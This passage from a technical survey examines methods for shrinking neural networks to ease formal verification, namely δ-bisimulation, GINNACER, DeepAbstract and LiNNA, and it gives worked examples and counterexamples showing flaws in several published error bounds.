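Here λ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), n is the largest number of neurons in a layer, and p is the largest number of groups in a layer. The largest absolute weight is w, the largest absolute input value is m, and L is an upper bound on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. The formula follows from letting each layer multiply the existing error by 2a and add b.

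The published theorem has (2/a)ᵏ instead of (2a)ᵏ. Chau and colleagues restate it with (2a)ᵏ and say they believe the original is a typo. They are right, because Prabhakar's proof adds up powers of 2a, and the published version would give a negative error whenever a is greater than 2.

The corrected formula can still fail when neurons have biases. It uses Lm to bound the hidden values, which assumes that a zero input produces zeros throughout the network. But a neuron with bias 100 outputs 100 at zero input, so a difference of δ in one of its outgoing weights changes the next neuron's weighted sum by 100δ, while the formula allows for only δ. Fixing this requires replacing Lm with a direct bound on the hidden values.

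Even for networks without biases, the bound grows quickly with depth. A network with the shape of the ACAS Xu networks and a largest weight of 1 has a = 50 and k = 7. The bound is then about 10¹² times b, and b is at least δ. To prove that an output stays below a limit, one would have to show that the reduced network's output stays below it by that margin. Chau and colleagues raise two other objections: the bound is tied to one input, and computing it requires L, which is hard to compute well. The first matters less for a bounded input set, because the largest input value gives one bound for all inputs.

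Prabhakar reports no experiments. Chau and colleagues wrote the first implementation of Prabhakar's method, which reduced MNIST networks in one to two seconds but preserved less accuracy than their own method, LiNNA.

### GINNACER: exact at a chosen point

Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, accept wide ranges far from a chosen input, called the centre, in exchange for no error at the centre itself. Their method, GINNACER, relies on the identity

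ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

If a neuron is active at the centre, GINNACER rewrites it in this form, so that the remaining ReLU outputs 0 there. Neurons that are inactive at the centre already output 0 there, so GINNACER leaves them unchanged. Every neuron is now a linear part plus a ReLU that outputs 0 at the centre.

The linear part alone is a lower bound, because a ReLU is never negative. For the upper bound, a group of neurons shares one ReLU, whose weights and bias are the largest in the group. Elboher and colleagues use the same rule for neurons that raise the output. GINNACER accepts a group only if the shared ReLU is also off at the centre. Both bounds then equal the linear part there, so the error is zero. Repeating this layer by layer, using the hidden values at the centre as the centre for the next layer, makes the bounds for the whole network exact at the original centre.

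Taking the largest weights requires nonnegative inputs, as in the method of Elboher and colleagues, so Manino and colleagues split each input x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. The split also fixes the earlier merging rule. For the tiny network, the rule now gives 3|x|, which is never below the original output, while the fix in the previous section worked only for x between −1 and 1.

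With its centre at x = 1, GINNACER writes the tiny network's hidden neurons as x + ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−x). They can share one ReLU without any loss, so only the lower bound is inexact:

| Input x | Original output | Interval network | Merging by largest weights, split input | GINNACER, centre at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 to 4 | at most 3 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | at most 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 4 | at most 3 | 1 |

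GINNACER removes ReLUs but keeps a linear part for every original neuron, so its networks are not smaller in the usual sense. They also took longer to run than the originals. On an ACAS Xu network, one evaluation took about 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 0.10 for the original, although the timings varied a lot and the code was not optimised for speed. Fewer ReLUs could still help a verifier that splits on them.

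Manino and colleagues compared GINNACER with Fast-Lin, interval networks, and the method of Elboher and colleagues. They used an ACAS Xu network, a 6x256 MNIST network, a network with nine hidden layers for industrial sounds, and the last 16 layers (about 61,000 ReLUs) of a network that detects people in photographs. For each network they chose a centre, sampled 10,000 points on the surface of a cube around it, and recorded the widest output range at any of them. They repeated this for cubes of different sizes.

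GINNACER's ranges were several orders of magnitude narrower than those of the other two reduction methods, even far from the centre. Near the centre, they were also narrower than Fast-Lin's. On the photograph network, Fast-Lin gave narrower ranges at large distances, but it needed a new calculation for every cube, while each reduced network stayed the same for all cubes.

The comparison probably favours GINNACER somewhat. The other two reduction methods had to use about as many neurons per layer as GINNACER had ReLUs, and the interval networks merged random pairs of neurons. A better choice of pairs might have narrowed their ranges. The experiment also measured the range at single inputs and did not try to prove any properties, so it doesn't show how many verification questions GINNACER would settle. Manino and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges are small only close to the centre, and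 that being exact there limits how many ReLUs the method can remove.

### The price of covering every input

Interval networks and GINNACER give valid bounds for every possible input, at least for ReLU networks. These reduced networks need to be built only once, whereas DeepPoly has to start again for each new input box. They also don't depend on the property being checked, so one network could be used for any number of properties. An exact bisimulation has the same advantage. A δ-bisimulation has it to a lesser degree, because its error bound grows with the size of the input.

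The guarantee has to cover inputs that never occur in practice. Chau and colleagues call methods that compare neurons by their weights "syntactic", and such methods do not use information about which inputs are realistic. For example, the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels, output almost the same value on most photographs because the two pixels have almost the same brightness. But their incoming weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are far apart, so a bisimulation would need δ = 1 to merge them. An interval network would give the merged neuron a weight between 0 and 1 on each pixel, so its value could lie anywhere from 0 to x₁ + x₂.

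## Merging neurons that behave alike on sample inputs

Neurons with different weights, such as those for two neighbouring pixels, can behave alike. One can find them by running the network on sample inputs and comparing their outputs. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges neurons on this basis. Chau and colleagues call comparing outputs "semantic" and comparing weights "syntactic".

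Unlike those of Elboher and colleagues, the reduced network isn't tied to one property or output. But the method needs sample inputs. Ashok and colleagues left out ACAS Xu partly because its training data are hard to obtain and partly because they expected such compact networks to contain little redundancy.

### Activation vectors and clusters

DeepAbstract runs the network on a fixed set of sample inputs, typically part of the training data, and records what each neuron outputs. The list of values for one neuron is its activation vector. With three samples, three neurons in the same layer might have these vectors:

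a: (0, 2, 5)
b: (0.1, 2, 4.8)
c: (3, 0, 1)

The distance between the vectors of a and b is the square root of 0.1² + 0² + 0.2², or about 0.22. The distance between those of a and c is about 5.4.

A standard algorithm, k-means clustering, then groups similar vectors. It places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With k = 2, it puts a and b in one group and c in its own group.

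DeepAbstract keeps the neuron closest to the centre of each group as the group's representative. Here a and b are equally close, so suppose it keeps a. It deletes b and adds b's outgoing weights to a's. A neuron in the next layer that received 2a − 0.5b + c now receives 1.5a + c. On the third sample, the sum changes from 8.6 to 8.5.

If a and b had the same value on every sample, merging them would leave the network's output unchanged on those samples. Bisimulation combines outgoing weights in the same way, but the neurons it merges are equal on all inputs. *Safer AI via Exploiting the Structure of Learned Systems* (Mohr, 2025), a dissertation by one of DeepAbstract's designers, describes experiments that looked for neurons that could be removed without changing the network's function. The experiments found none among the neurons that contribute to the output.

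The number of clusters, k, determines how many neurons remain. The user sets the lowest acceptable accuracy, and the method chooses k for each hidden layer by binary search, from the first layer to the last. It tries a middle value, then a smaller one if the accuracy is still acceptable and a larger one if it isn't. This assumes that fewer clusters always mean lower accuracy, which need not be true, but Ashok and colleagues found the search a good enough substitute for trying every number. The method computes each layer's activation vectors on the network with the earlier layers already reduced.

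The search starts with the layers nearest the input, which is a little odd. Ashok and colleagues expect merges near the output to do the least harm, because fewer layers remain to amplify the error. Merges in the early layers can use up the allowed loss of accuracy before the search reaches the later ones.

### Reduction rates on MNIST

Ashok and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks of different sizes and reduced them, allowing test accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point.

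| Network | Hidden neurons | Reduction rate | Neurons left (about) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x100 | 300 | 15.5% | 254 | 0.40 |
| 4x100 | 400 | 15.5% | 338 | 0.41 |
| 5x100 | 500 | 21.2% | 394 | 0.21 |
| 6x100 | 600 | 13.3% | 520 | 0.10 |
| 6x50 | 300 | 5.7% | 283 | 0.10 |
| 6x200 | 1,200 | 30.2% | 838 | 0.10 |
| 6x300 | 1,800 | 39.9% | 1,082 | 0.20 |
| 6x1000 | 6,000 | 61.7% | 2,298 | 0.01 |

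The reduction rate rises from 5.7% to 61.7% as layers get wider, but shows no clear trend with depth. Ashok and colleagues suggest that each layer needs some minimum number of neurons, so more can be removed from a wider layer. A second experiment supports this for the later layers. When they reduced networks until the accuracy was about 95%, each of the last three hidden layers had around 30 neurons left, whether it had started with 50 or 500.

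But the totals in the table don't fit a fixed minimum. The reduced 6x1000 network still has about eight times as many neurons as the reduced 6x50 network. The accuracy losses are also well below the one point allowed, so some of these networks could probably have lost more neurons. Mohr reports that in later experiments DeepAbstract removed about 40% of the neurons before accuracy fell, far more than the table shows for networks 100 neurons wide. The reduction rate depends heavily on the network and on how much accuracy loss is allowed.

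The reduced networks are faster to verify. For the 6x500 network, DeepPoly's running time fell from 3,412 to 819 seconds, plus 53 seconds to build the reduced network. DeepPoly hit the one-hour limit on the 6x1000 network but finished in about 20 minutes on the reduced version. But as with pruning, these proofs apply only to the reduced networks.

### Carrying a proof back to the original network

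To transfer a proof from the reduced network to the original, one has to know how much their outputs can differ. Ashok and colleagues start from the replacement error ε, the distance between the activation vectors of a removed neuron and its representative. In the example, ε is 0.22, so the two neurons' activations can't differ by more than 0.22 on any single sample. Errors from earlier layers pass through the weights, and each layer adds its own ε, which gives a bound on the output error for every sample input.

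Robustness questions also involve perturbed inputs. For these, the paper's first bound is the product of all the weight matrices applied to the perturbation, plus the error from merging. Ashok and colleagues warn that this bound may be too coarse to be useful, but it is also incorrect, because it uses signed weights, which let positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two paths, whose weights multiply to 1 and −1. These add up to 0, so with no neurons merged, the formula implies that the output never changes. But the output is |x|, which rises from 0 to r as x moves from 0 to r. Using the absolute values of the weights would fix the formula and give a bound of 2r.

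Their second approach, called lifting, first runs DeepPoly on the reduced network and then widens the bounds to allow for the merged neurons. If a representative's value lies between l and u, lifting assumes that the neurons it replaced lie between l − ε and u + ε. A neuron in the next layer then has these bounds on its total:

upper bound = bias + sum of w(u + ε) over positive w + sum of w(l − ε) over negative w
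lower bound = bias + sum of w(l − ε) over positive w + sum of w(u + ε) over negative w

Here w stands for the incoming weights in the reduced network. In a hidden layer, ReLU then replaces negative bounds with zero, and the calculation continues to the next layer. According to the paper's lifting theorem, the resulting ranges contain the bounds that DeepPoly would compute on the original network. Because the formula combines intervals, it loses the relations between neurons that DeepPoly tracks.

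In the paper's worked example, DeepPoly bounds the first output of a small reduced network between 5 and 13 and the second between 0 and 4, so the first is always larger. After lifting, the first output is at least 5 − 2ε and the second at most 4 + ε. The proof carries over only if 5 − 2ε > 4 + ε, so ε must be below ⅓.

Ashok and colleagues tested the full procedure on a 6x300 MNIST network and 200 images. The table's first row gives the result of running DeepPoly directly on the original network.

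| Neurons removed in layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Reduction rate | Images proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 197 | 48 min |
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 min |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 min |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

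At a reduction rate of 14.7%, the procedure took a quarter less time and lost only two proofs. Clustering and merging took 13 seconds and lifting took 5, so nearly all the time went into running DeepPoly. Removing more neurons saved at most two more minutes. At 19.4%, DeepPoly still proved the reduced network robust for 196 images, but none of those proofs held after the widening.

Merging neurons in early layers does the most damage, because the weights of all the later layers multiply the resulting errors. Removing ten more neurons from layer 3 reduced the number of proofs by five, while removing 25 more from layer 4 did not reduce it. But removing another 50 from layer 4 reduced it by 127.

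In the first experiment, a network of the same shape lost 39.9% of its neurons with almost no effect on accuracy. Lifting fails even when less than half that share is removed. Test accuracy depends only on which label has the best score, so it can stay the same while the scores shift, whereas lifting has to allow for the worst combination of errors in every layer. Ladner and Althoff similarly observe that DeepAbstract achieves large reductions without formal error bounds, but that 80–90% of the neurons remain when such bounds are required.

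### Two neurons that agree only at zero

LiVe Lab's *Abstraction of Neural Network*, a project page by the research group behind DeepAbstract, describes the method as reducing networks "while keeping guarantees". The lifting theorem is meant to provide the guarantee for robustness, but it is false as stated. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show this:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
y = a − b

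The output y equals x for every input. Suppose the sample contains only x = 0. Both neurons output 0 there, so their activation vectors are identical, ε is 0, and clustering can merge them. If a is the representative, its new outgoing weight is 1 − 1 = 0, and the reduced network outputs 0 for every input.

This is correct on the sample. Over all inputs between −r and r, DeepPoly bounds a between 0 and r. Lifting widens this range by ε = 0 and multiplies it by the weight 0, so the lifted range for y contains only 0, although the original output takes every value from −r to r.

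The mistake can produce a false proof of robustness. If we add a bias of 0.1 to y and give the network a second output that is always 0, the first output of the reduced network is always larger by 0.1, so lifting proves robustness at x = 0 for every radius. But in the original network, the second output is larger whenever x is below −0.1.

The error is in a step of the proof that treats the positive part of a merged weight as the sum of the positive parts of the original weights. In the example, the merged weight is 0, so its positive part is 0, but the positive parts of 1 and −1 add up to 1. The step is valid only if the merged neurons' weights to a given neuron in the next layer all have the same sign. This will almost never be true throughout a trained network, because two neurons that each feed 300 others will usually have weights of opposite sign on many of those connections.

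The proof has a second gap. It assumes, citing the definition of ε, that the bounds of every merged neuron lie within ε of the representative's bounds. But ε measures the distance between the neurons only on the sample inputs, while the bounds cover the whole region. This gap appears on its own if b is replaced with ReLU(2x) and the output is a + b, so that both outgoing weights are positive. The neurons still agree at 0. If the method keeps a, the reduced network outputs 2ReLU(x) and the lifted range is 0 to 2r, but the original output reaches 3r.

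Even with more samples, two neurons can agree on every sample and still differ on other inputs. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) agree at x = 0 and x = 1 but differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5. The problem is worse for images, because the box around an image has hundreds of dimensions and will often contain no sample other than the image itself.

### What would restore the guarantee

The missing assumption is that ε bounds the gap between each removed neuron and its representative on every input in the region, not only on the samples. Lifting must also multiply ε by the right weights. In the first example, the largest gap between a and b over the region is r, but the published formula multiplies r by the merged weight, which is 0, so the output range still contains only 0.

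Splitting the original total into two parts shows which weight to use. If a and b have outgoing weights v and w, and a is the representative, then

va + wb = (v + w)a + w(b − a)

The first part is what the reduced network computes. The second is the error, which is at most |w|ε in either direction, where w is the removed neuron's own weight. Lifting should therefore widen the next neuron's total in both directions by the sum of |w|ε over all the removed neurons. In the first example, this gives 0 ± r, which is exactly the true range. In the second, it gives −r to 3r, which covers the true range of 0 to 3r. The same argument works in every later layer, starting from the bounds that already include the earlier errors.

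When the weights differ in sign, the published formula can widen the total by much less than the possible error. If v = 0.5 and w = −0.4, the merged weight is 0.1, so the formula widens the total by 0.1ε, but the error can be as large as 0.4ε. When the weights have the same sign, the formula widens the total by more than necessary.

Bounding the gap between a removed neuron and its representative over the whole region takes extra work. One can compute bounds for both and subtract them, but this means analysing the neurons that merging was supposed to eliminate. The calculation must also be repeated for each image and radius, whereas the sampled ε is calculated only once. Ladner and Althoff accept the extra work and use quick interval bounds on the removed neurons over the whole input set.

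Another option is to bound how fast the gap can change. If the gap is at most g at the centre of the box, and moving every input by up to d increases it by at most Kd, then it is at most g + Kr anywhere in the box. In the first example, g = 0 and K = 1, which gives the correct bound of r. For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, K is a sum of the absolute values of hundreds of weights, so the bound may be too loose to help.

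The flaw may cause fewer wrong answers in practice than these examples suggest, because the paper measures ε as the distance between two activation vectors, which grows with the number of samples. If two neurons differ by 0.1 on each of 10,000 samples, ε is 10, a hundred times the gap on any one sample. This margin could happen to be large enough for inputs outside the sample. It may also help explain why lifting broke down so quickly in the experiment. For the sample inputs themselves, the largest single gap would be a valid and much tighter choice of ε.

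But the largest difference between a neuron and its replacement on the sample is not a safe limit for other inputs. Chau and colleagues checked this for their own method, which also chooses replacements from activation vectors. On unseen MNIST test images, some neurons differed from their replacements by more than they ever had on the sample, although the typical difference was much smaller. These were ordinary test images, not perturbed images chosen to make the differences large.

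The 200-image experiment can't show whether lifting gives wrong answers. DeepPoly had already proved 197 of the images robust on the original network, so even a method that labeled every image robust would have been wrong about at most three. A more informative test would use images with known counterexamples and count how often lifting labels them robust.

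## Replacing neurons with linear combinations of basis neurons

A neuron can be redundant even if it resembles no other neuron in its layer. For example, a layer might contain the neurons ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels and therefore never negative. On images where both pixels vary, no two of these neurons behave alike, so DeepAbstract has no good pair to merge. But the third neuron always equals the sum of the other two, so the network can do without it.

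LiNNA, the method of Chau and colleagues, keeps some neurons in each layer, called basis neurons, and replaces every other neuron with a weighted sum of them. One basis neuron can help replace many others, whereas a representative in DeepAbstract replaces only the neurons in its own group. Merging two similar neurons is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. LiNNA can also replace ReLU(2x) with twice ReLU(x), a redundancy that bisimulation misses.

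### A worked replacement

LiNNA starts from activation vectors, as DeepAbstract does. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and four samples give these vectors:

n₁: (2, 1, 5, 4)
n₂: (1, 0, 2, 1)
n₃: (0, 1, 1, 2)

On every sample, n₁ = 2n₂ + n₃. To remove n₁, LiNNA multiplies its outgoing weights by the coefficients 2 and 1 and adds the results to the outgoing weights of n₂ and n₃. With the weights that Chau and colleagues use in their own illustration, and two neurons in the next layer, this gives:

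| Neuron | Outgoing weights before | Outgoing weights after |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 1 and 2 | removed |
| n₂ | −1 and 3 | −1 + 2×1 = 1 and 3 + 2×2 = 7 |
| n₃ | −2 and 1 | −2 + 1×1 = −1 and 1 + 1×2 = 3 |

On the third sample, the original neurons output 5, 2 and 1, so the next layer receives 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 and 10 + 6 + 1 = 17. After the replacement, it receives 2 − 1 = 1 and 14 + 3 = 17. The weighted sum goes directly into the next layer's inputs and doesn't require a separate neuron, so the result is an ordinary network with one fewer neuron.

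No single neuron could replace n₁. Its activation vector is 4.5 away from n₂'s and 4.9 away from n₃'s. Scaling helps, but the best multiple of n₂ is still 1.8 away, and the best multiple of n₃ is 3.7 away. If DeepAbstract had to form two clusters, it would keep n₁ in its own cluster and merge n₂ with n₃, whose vectors are 2 apart. With n₂ as the representative, the merged neuron would have outgoing weights −3 and 4. On the second sample, the next layer would then receive 1 and 2 instead of −1 and 3.

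The weighted sum reproduces n₁ exactly here, but Chau and colleagues note that exact matches virtually never occur in trained networks. The method therefore has to choose the basis and the coefficients so that the error stays small.

### Choosing the basis

In the worked example, any two of the three neurons could form the basis, since the same relation gives n₂ = ½n₁ − ½n₃ and n₃ = n₁ − 2n₂. In a larger layer the choice matters, and there are too many possible bases to try them all. For example, a layer of 100 neurons has about 10²⁹ subsets of 50.

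LiNNA evaluates a basis by its projection error. It treats the activation vectors as columns of a matrix, finds the weighted sum of basis columns closest to each column, and measures the difference. Finding the best basis of a given size is called column subset selection in numerical analysis. *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2025) lists the version that minimises the sum of the squared differences as NP-complete. If the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption of complexity theory, is true, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum on every matrix. LiNNA therefore offers two shortcuts.

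One way to choose the basis is greedy removal, which starts with every neuron included. In each round, it tries removing each remaining neuron, computes the new projection error of that neuron's layer, and removes the neuron that gives the smallest error. Because the search covers all layers at once, it also determines how many neurons each layer keeps. Halving a 3x100 network this way takes 150 rounds and about 34,000 trial removals, or fewer trials if the program reuses results for layers that have not changed.

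(The published pseudocode has a slip. It resets the smallest error found so far only once, before the first round. Later removals never have a smaller error, so a literal implementation would pick the same neuron in every round. The reset belongs at the start of each round.)

A greedy search can miss the best basis. Suppose three neurons have the activation vectors (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one can be kept. Removing any of them in the first round adds no error, because each is a linear combination of the other two. If the search happens to remove (1, 1), the final error is 1.41, whereas keeping (1, 1) would have given an error of 1.

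For the greedy approach, Chau and colleagues cite *Greedy Column Subset Selection* by Altschuler, Bhaskara and colleagues (2016), which proves a guarantee for an algorithm that adds columns one at a time and may use more columns than the optimum it is compared with. To capture at least 90% of what the best k columns capture, the theorem requires 160k/σ columns, where σ measures how independent the best columns are and is never more than 1. Even for k = 1, this is at least 160 columns, more than a layer of 100 neurons has. The theorem therefore gives no assurance for networks of this size, and the argument for greedy selection is that it tends to work well in practice. The released code, which Chau, Mohr and Křetínský document in *LiNNA*, includes both the adding and the removing version.

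The other shortcut keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most over the samples, on the assumption that they carry the most information. It needs only one variance per neuron, but the user must choose how many neurons to keep in each layer. In the worked example, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 10 for n₁ and to 2 for each of the others. The heuristic would therefore keep n₁, which was removed above, and one of the other two neurons. If it keeps n₃, the outgoing weights become 0.5 and 3.5 for n₁ and −1.5 and −0.5 for n₃. The third sample again gives 1 and 17.

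High variance is only a rough guide to which neurons are needed. If two high-variance neurons are identical, the heuristic keeps both, although one could replace the other without error. A neuron that outputs 5 on every sample has zero variance, so it is among the first removed. But LiNNA's weighted sums have no constant term, so they may be unable to reproduce the 5. Adding the neuron's contribution to the next layer's biases, as NARv does when it freezes a neuron, would solve this.

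Variance also depends on a neuron's scale, which does not affect what a ReLU network computes. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the variance by 100. The projection error also depends on scale, because neither measure accounts for the outgoing weights. A greedy method could therefore remove neurons from one layer before another just because that layer's activations are smaller. Multiplying each activation vector by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights would remove this dependence.

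### Finding the coefficients

Once the basis is fixed, each removed neuron needs its coefficients. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors of the basis neurons, and z the activation vector of the removed neuron. Orthogonal projection gives the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors over the samples:

α = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

In the worked example, with n₂ and n₃ as the basis, AᵀA has rows (6, 4) and (4, 6), and Aᵀz = (16, 14). Solving 6α₁ + 4α₂ = 16 and 4α₁ + 6α₂ = 14 gives α = (2, 1), as expected.

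LiNNA can instead use a linear program that minimises the sum of absolute errors. For each sample, the program has two non-negative variables, one for the amount by which the weighted sum is too high and one for the amount by which it is too low. It minimises their total. (Mohr's dissertation swaps the descriptions of the two methods.)

The two methods give different results when no exact relation exists. Suppose n₁ outputs 3 instead of 2 on the first sample, so its vector is (3, 1, 5, 4). The last row of the table adds a third option, which minimises the largest error.

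| What the coefficients minimise | Coefficients of n₂ and n₃ | Errors on the four samples | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (projection) | 2.3 and 0.8 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sum of absolute values (linear program) | 2 and 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Largest error | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear program keeps the old relation and puts the whole error on the one sample that breaks it, while projection spreads the error out. The last row would be the natural choice for a guarantee, because the error theorem below depends on the largest error. A linear program can also compute the coefficients in that row, but Chau and colleagues do not consider this option.

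The formula for α requires linearly independent basis vectors. If they are not independent, some basis neurons are themselves redundant, and LiNNA can replace those directly. Almost dependent vectors cause more trouble. For example, with basis vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the vector (1, 2) has the coefficients −99 and 100. The fit is exact on both samples, but if a change in an earlier layer shifts one basis neuron by 0.01, the replacement shifts by about 1.

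An earlier compression method, from *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (Chee, Damle and colleagues, 2021), deals with this problem when it chooses the basis. It too keeps some neurons, writes the rest as linear combinations of them and adds the scaled weights to the next layer. It selects the neurons to keep with a standard matrix factorisation (QR with column pivoting). Each step picks the neuron whose activation vector has the largest unexplained part, meaning the part that the neurons chosen so far cannot reproduce. In the worked example, it picks n₁ first because n₁ has the longest vector. The unexplained part then has length 0.7 for n₂ and 1.3 for n₃, so it picks n₃ next. A near-copy of a chosen neuron has almost no unexplained part, so the method rarely picks one, and the coefficients usually stay moderate. The method can also stop as soon as the unexplained parts are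 small enough, so the user can set an accuracy instead of a number of neurons.

Chee and colleagues prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer. The root-mean-square error of the reduced network is at most that of the original plus the root-mean-square difference between the two networks. With high probability, the sample gives an upper bound on this difference, with a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. Because the bound is on an average over new inputs from the same source as the sample, it allows large differences on rare inputs, and a verifier has to rule those differences out.

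### Restoring neurons

LiNNA can undo individual replacements. Chau and colleagues mainly use this for counterexamples, their term for inputs that the reduced network labels differently from the original, and restore neurons until the labels agree. LiNNA's reduced networks can err in either direction, unlike those of Elboher and colleagues, so repairing every known disagreement does not prove anything about other inputs.

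There are three rules for choosing which neuron to restore:

- The difference-guided rule compares each removed neuron's value on the counterexample with the weighted sum that replaced it, and restores the neuron with the largest gap.
- The gradient-guided rule also takes into account how the reduced network would have to change to match the original's output.
- The look-ahead rule tries restoring each removed neuron in turn and picks the one that brings the output closest to the original's.

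The neuron with the largest gap is not always the most important one to restore. Suppose one removed neuron has a gap of 3 and a single outgoing weight of 0.01, while another has a gap of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. The difference-guided rule restores the first neuron, which changes the next layer's total by only 0.03, whereas restoring the second would change it by 2. Look-ahead accounts for these effects but must evaluate the network once for every removed neuron.

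The gradient-guided rule is meant to capture the effect on the output with less computation. It simulates one training step that would bring the reduced network's output closer to the original's. For each neuron, it subtracts the neuron's original value from the weighted sum before and after the step, then multiplies the two differences. It restores the neuron with the largest product. The aim is to find neurons whose restoration would change the network in the same direction as the training step.

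As printed, the score favours neurons whose restoration would work against the training step. Suppose a neuron's original value is 5 and its weighted sum is 3, so restoring it raises the value by 2. If the training step raises the sum to 3.5, the product is (−1.5)(−2) = 3. If the step lowers the sum to 2.5, the product is (−2.5)(−2) = 5, which is higher even though restoring the neuron would move its value the other way. Multiplying the change from the training step by the change from restoring would give the intended order, with scores of (0.5)(2) = 1 in the first case and (−0.5)(2) = −1 in the second.

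Restoring a neuron reverses the replacement. For n₁ in the worked example, LiNNA subtracts 2×(1, 2) from the outgoing weights of n₂ and 1×(1, 2) from those of n₃, then gives n₁ its own outgoing weights back. (The published formula subtracts multiples of the basis neuron's own weights, which must be an indexing error. It would leave n₂ with the weights 3 and 1 instead of −1 and 3.)

The incoming weights may need adjusting, because the previous layer may also have changed. Suppose n₁ originally received p with weight 3 and q with weight 1, and LiNNA has replaced p with 2q. The restored n₁ must then receive q with weight 1 + 3×2 = 7. LiNNA keeps track of the weights that replacements have added between each pair of layers, so it can restore neurons in any order. It can therefore take all the other replacements into account when choosing which neuron to restore, whereas greedy removal picks its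 early neurons before the later replacements have been made.

The other removed neurons keep their old coefficients, which use only the old basis. One could add the restored neuron to the basis and project the others again, which would either lower each neuron's sum of squared errors on the samples or leave it unchanged.

### How replacement errors grow

Chau and colleagues prove a bound on how far the reduced network's outputs can be from the original's. It uses five quantities:

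- L is the number of layers, including the input and output layers.
- λ is the steepest slope of any activation function, which is 1 for ReLU.
- ‖W‖ is the largest total of absolute incoming weights for any neuron.
- ε is the replacement error, the largest gap between a removed neuron and its weighted sum on any input in the set considered.
- η limits the weight that replacements add. For a neuron in the next layer, multiply each removed neuron's weight to it by the sum of that removed neuron's coefficients, add up the products and take the absolute value. η is the largest result in the network.

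The difference between the two networks' outputs is then at most

b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), where a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε

The paper uses ‖W‖₁, which usually means the largest total of any neuron's outgoing weights. But the proof needs the largest total of incoming weights, because the errors from all the removed neurons that feed into one neuron can add up.

The formula comes from bounding the error one layer at a time. Suppose every neuron kept in a layer is off by at most d. The original weights pass on at most ‖W‖d, and the added weights at most ηd. The replacements in this layer contribute another ‖W‖ε. After the activation function, the error is at most ad + b. Starting from zero at the input and repeating this L − 1 times gives b + ab + a²b + … + a^(L−2)b, which sums to the formula.

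With λ = 1, ‖W‖ = 5, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, a is 6 and b is 0.05. For five layers, the bound is 0.05 × (1 + 6 + 36 + 216) = 12.95. Although the replacements are accurate to within 0.01, the bound guarantees that both networks give the same label only if that label's score exceeds every other score by more than 25.9.

The published bound also counts one step too many. LiNNA never replaces inputs, so the first hidden layer has no error, and errors can begin only with the replacements made there. The exponent can therefore be L − 2 instead of L − 1:

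| Layers L | Hidden layers | Published bound | Bound with exponent L − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.15 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.95 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 4 | 77.75 | 12.95 |
| 8 | 6 | 2,799.35 | 466.55 |

This correction helps by a factor of about a, but each extra layer still multiplies the bound by about 6. In Prabhakar's bound for δ-bisimulations, the factor per layer is twice the layer width times the largest weight. The norm ‖W‖ is at most half of this factor and usually much less, so LiNNA's bound tends to grow more slowly if η is small.

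### When coefficients have opposite signs

The definition of η is not safe, because it adds up coefficients before taking absolute values. Suppose z₃ = 3z₁ − 3z₂ and z₃ has an outgoing weight of 1. The coefficients add up to 0, so η = 0. But if earlier replacements make z₁ too high by d and z₂ too low by d, the weighted sum is off by 3d + 3d = 6d. The published proof does not cover this case because it replaces the error of every basis neuron with +d, as if all the errors had the same sign.

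The theorem itself can fail as a result. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers:

p = ReLU(x), r = ReLU(0.001x)
z₁ = ReLU(p + r), z₂ = ReLU(p − r), z₃ = ReLU(2p)
y = z₃

For every such x, z₁ is 1.001x, z₂ is 0.999x and z₃ is 2x, so z₃ = 1000z₁ − 1000z₂ exactly. If we replace z₃ with this combination and r with 0 times p, the replacement error is at most 0.001, ‖W‖ is 2 and η is 0, so the theorem bounds the output error by 0.002 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.014. But without r, z₁ and z₂ are equal, so the reduced network outputs 0 for every x, while the original outputs 2 at x = 1.

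The example is contrived, since p could have replaced r exactly and coefficients of 1,000 are extreme. But coefficients with opposite signs are common. The published η is 0 even in the worked example, where the variance heuristic replaces n₂ with ½n₁ − ½n₃.

The remedy is to take absolute values inside the sums:

η = the largest value, over all neurons s in the next layer, of Σᵢ |w(s,i)| Σⱼ |αᵢⱼ|

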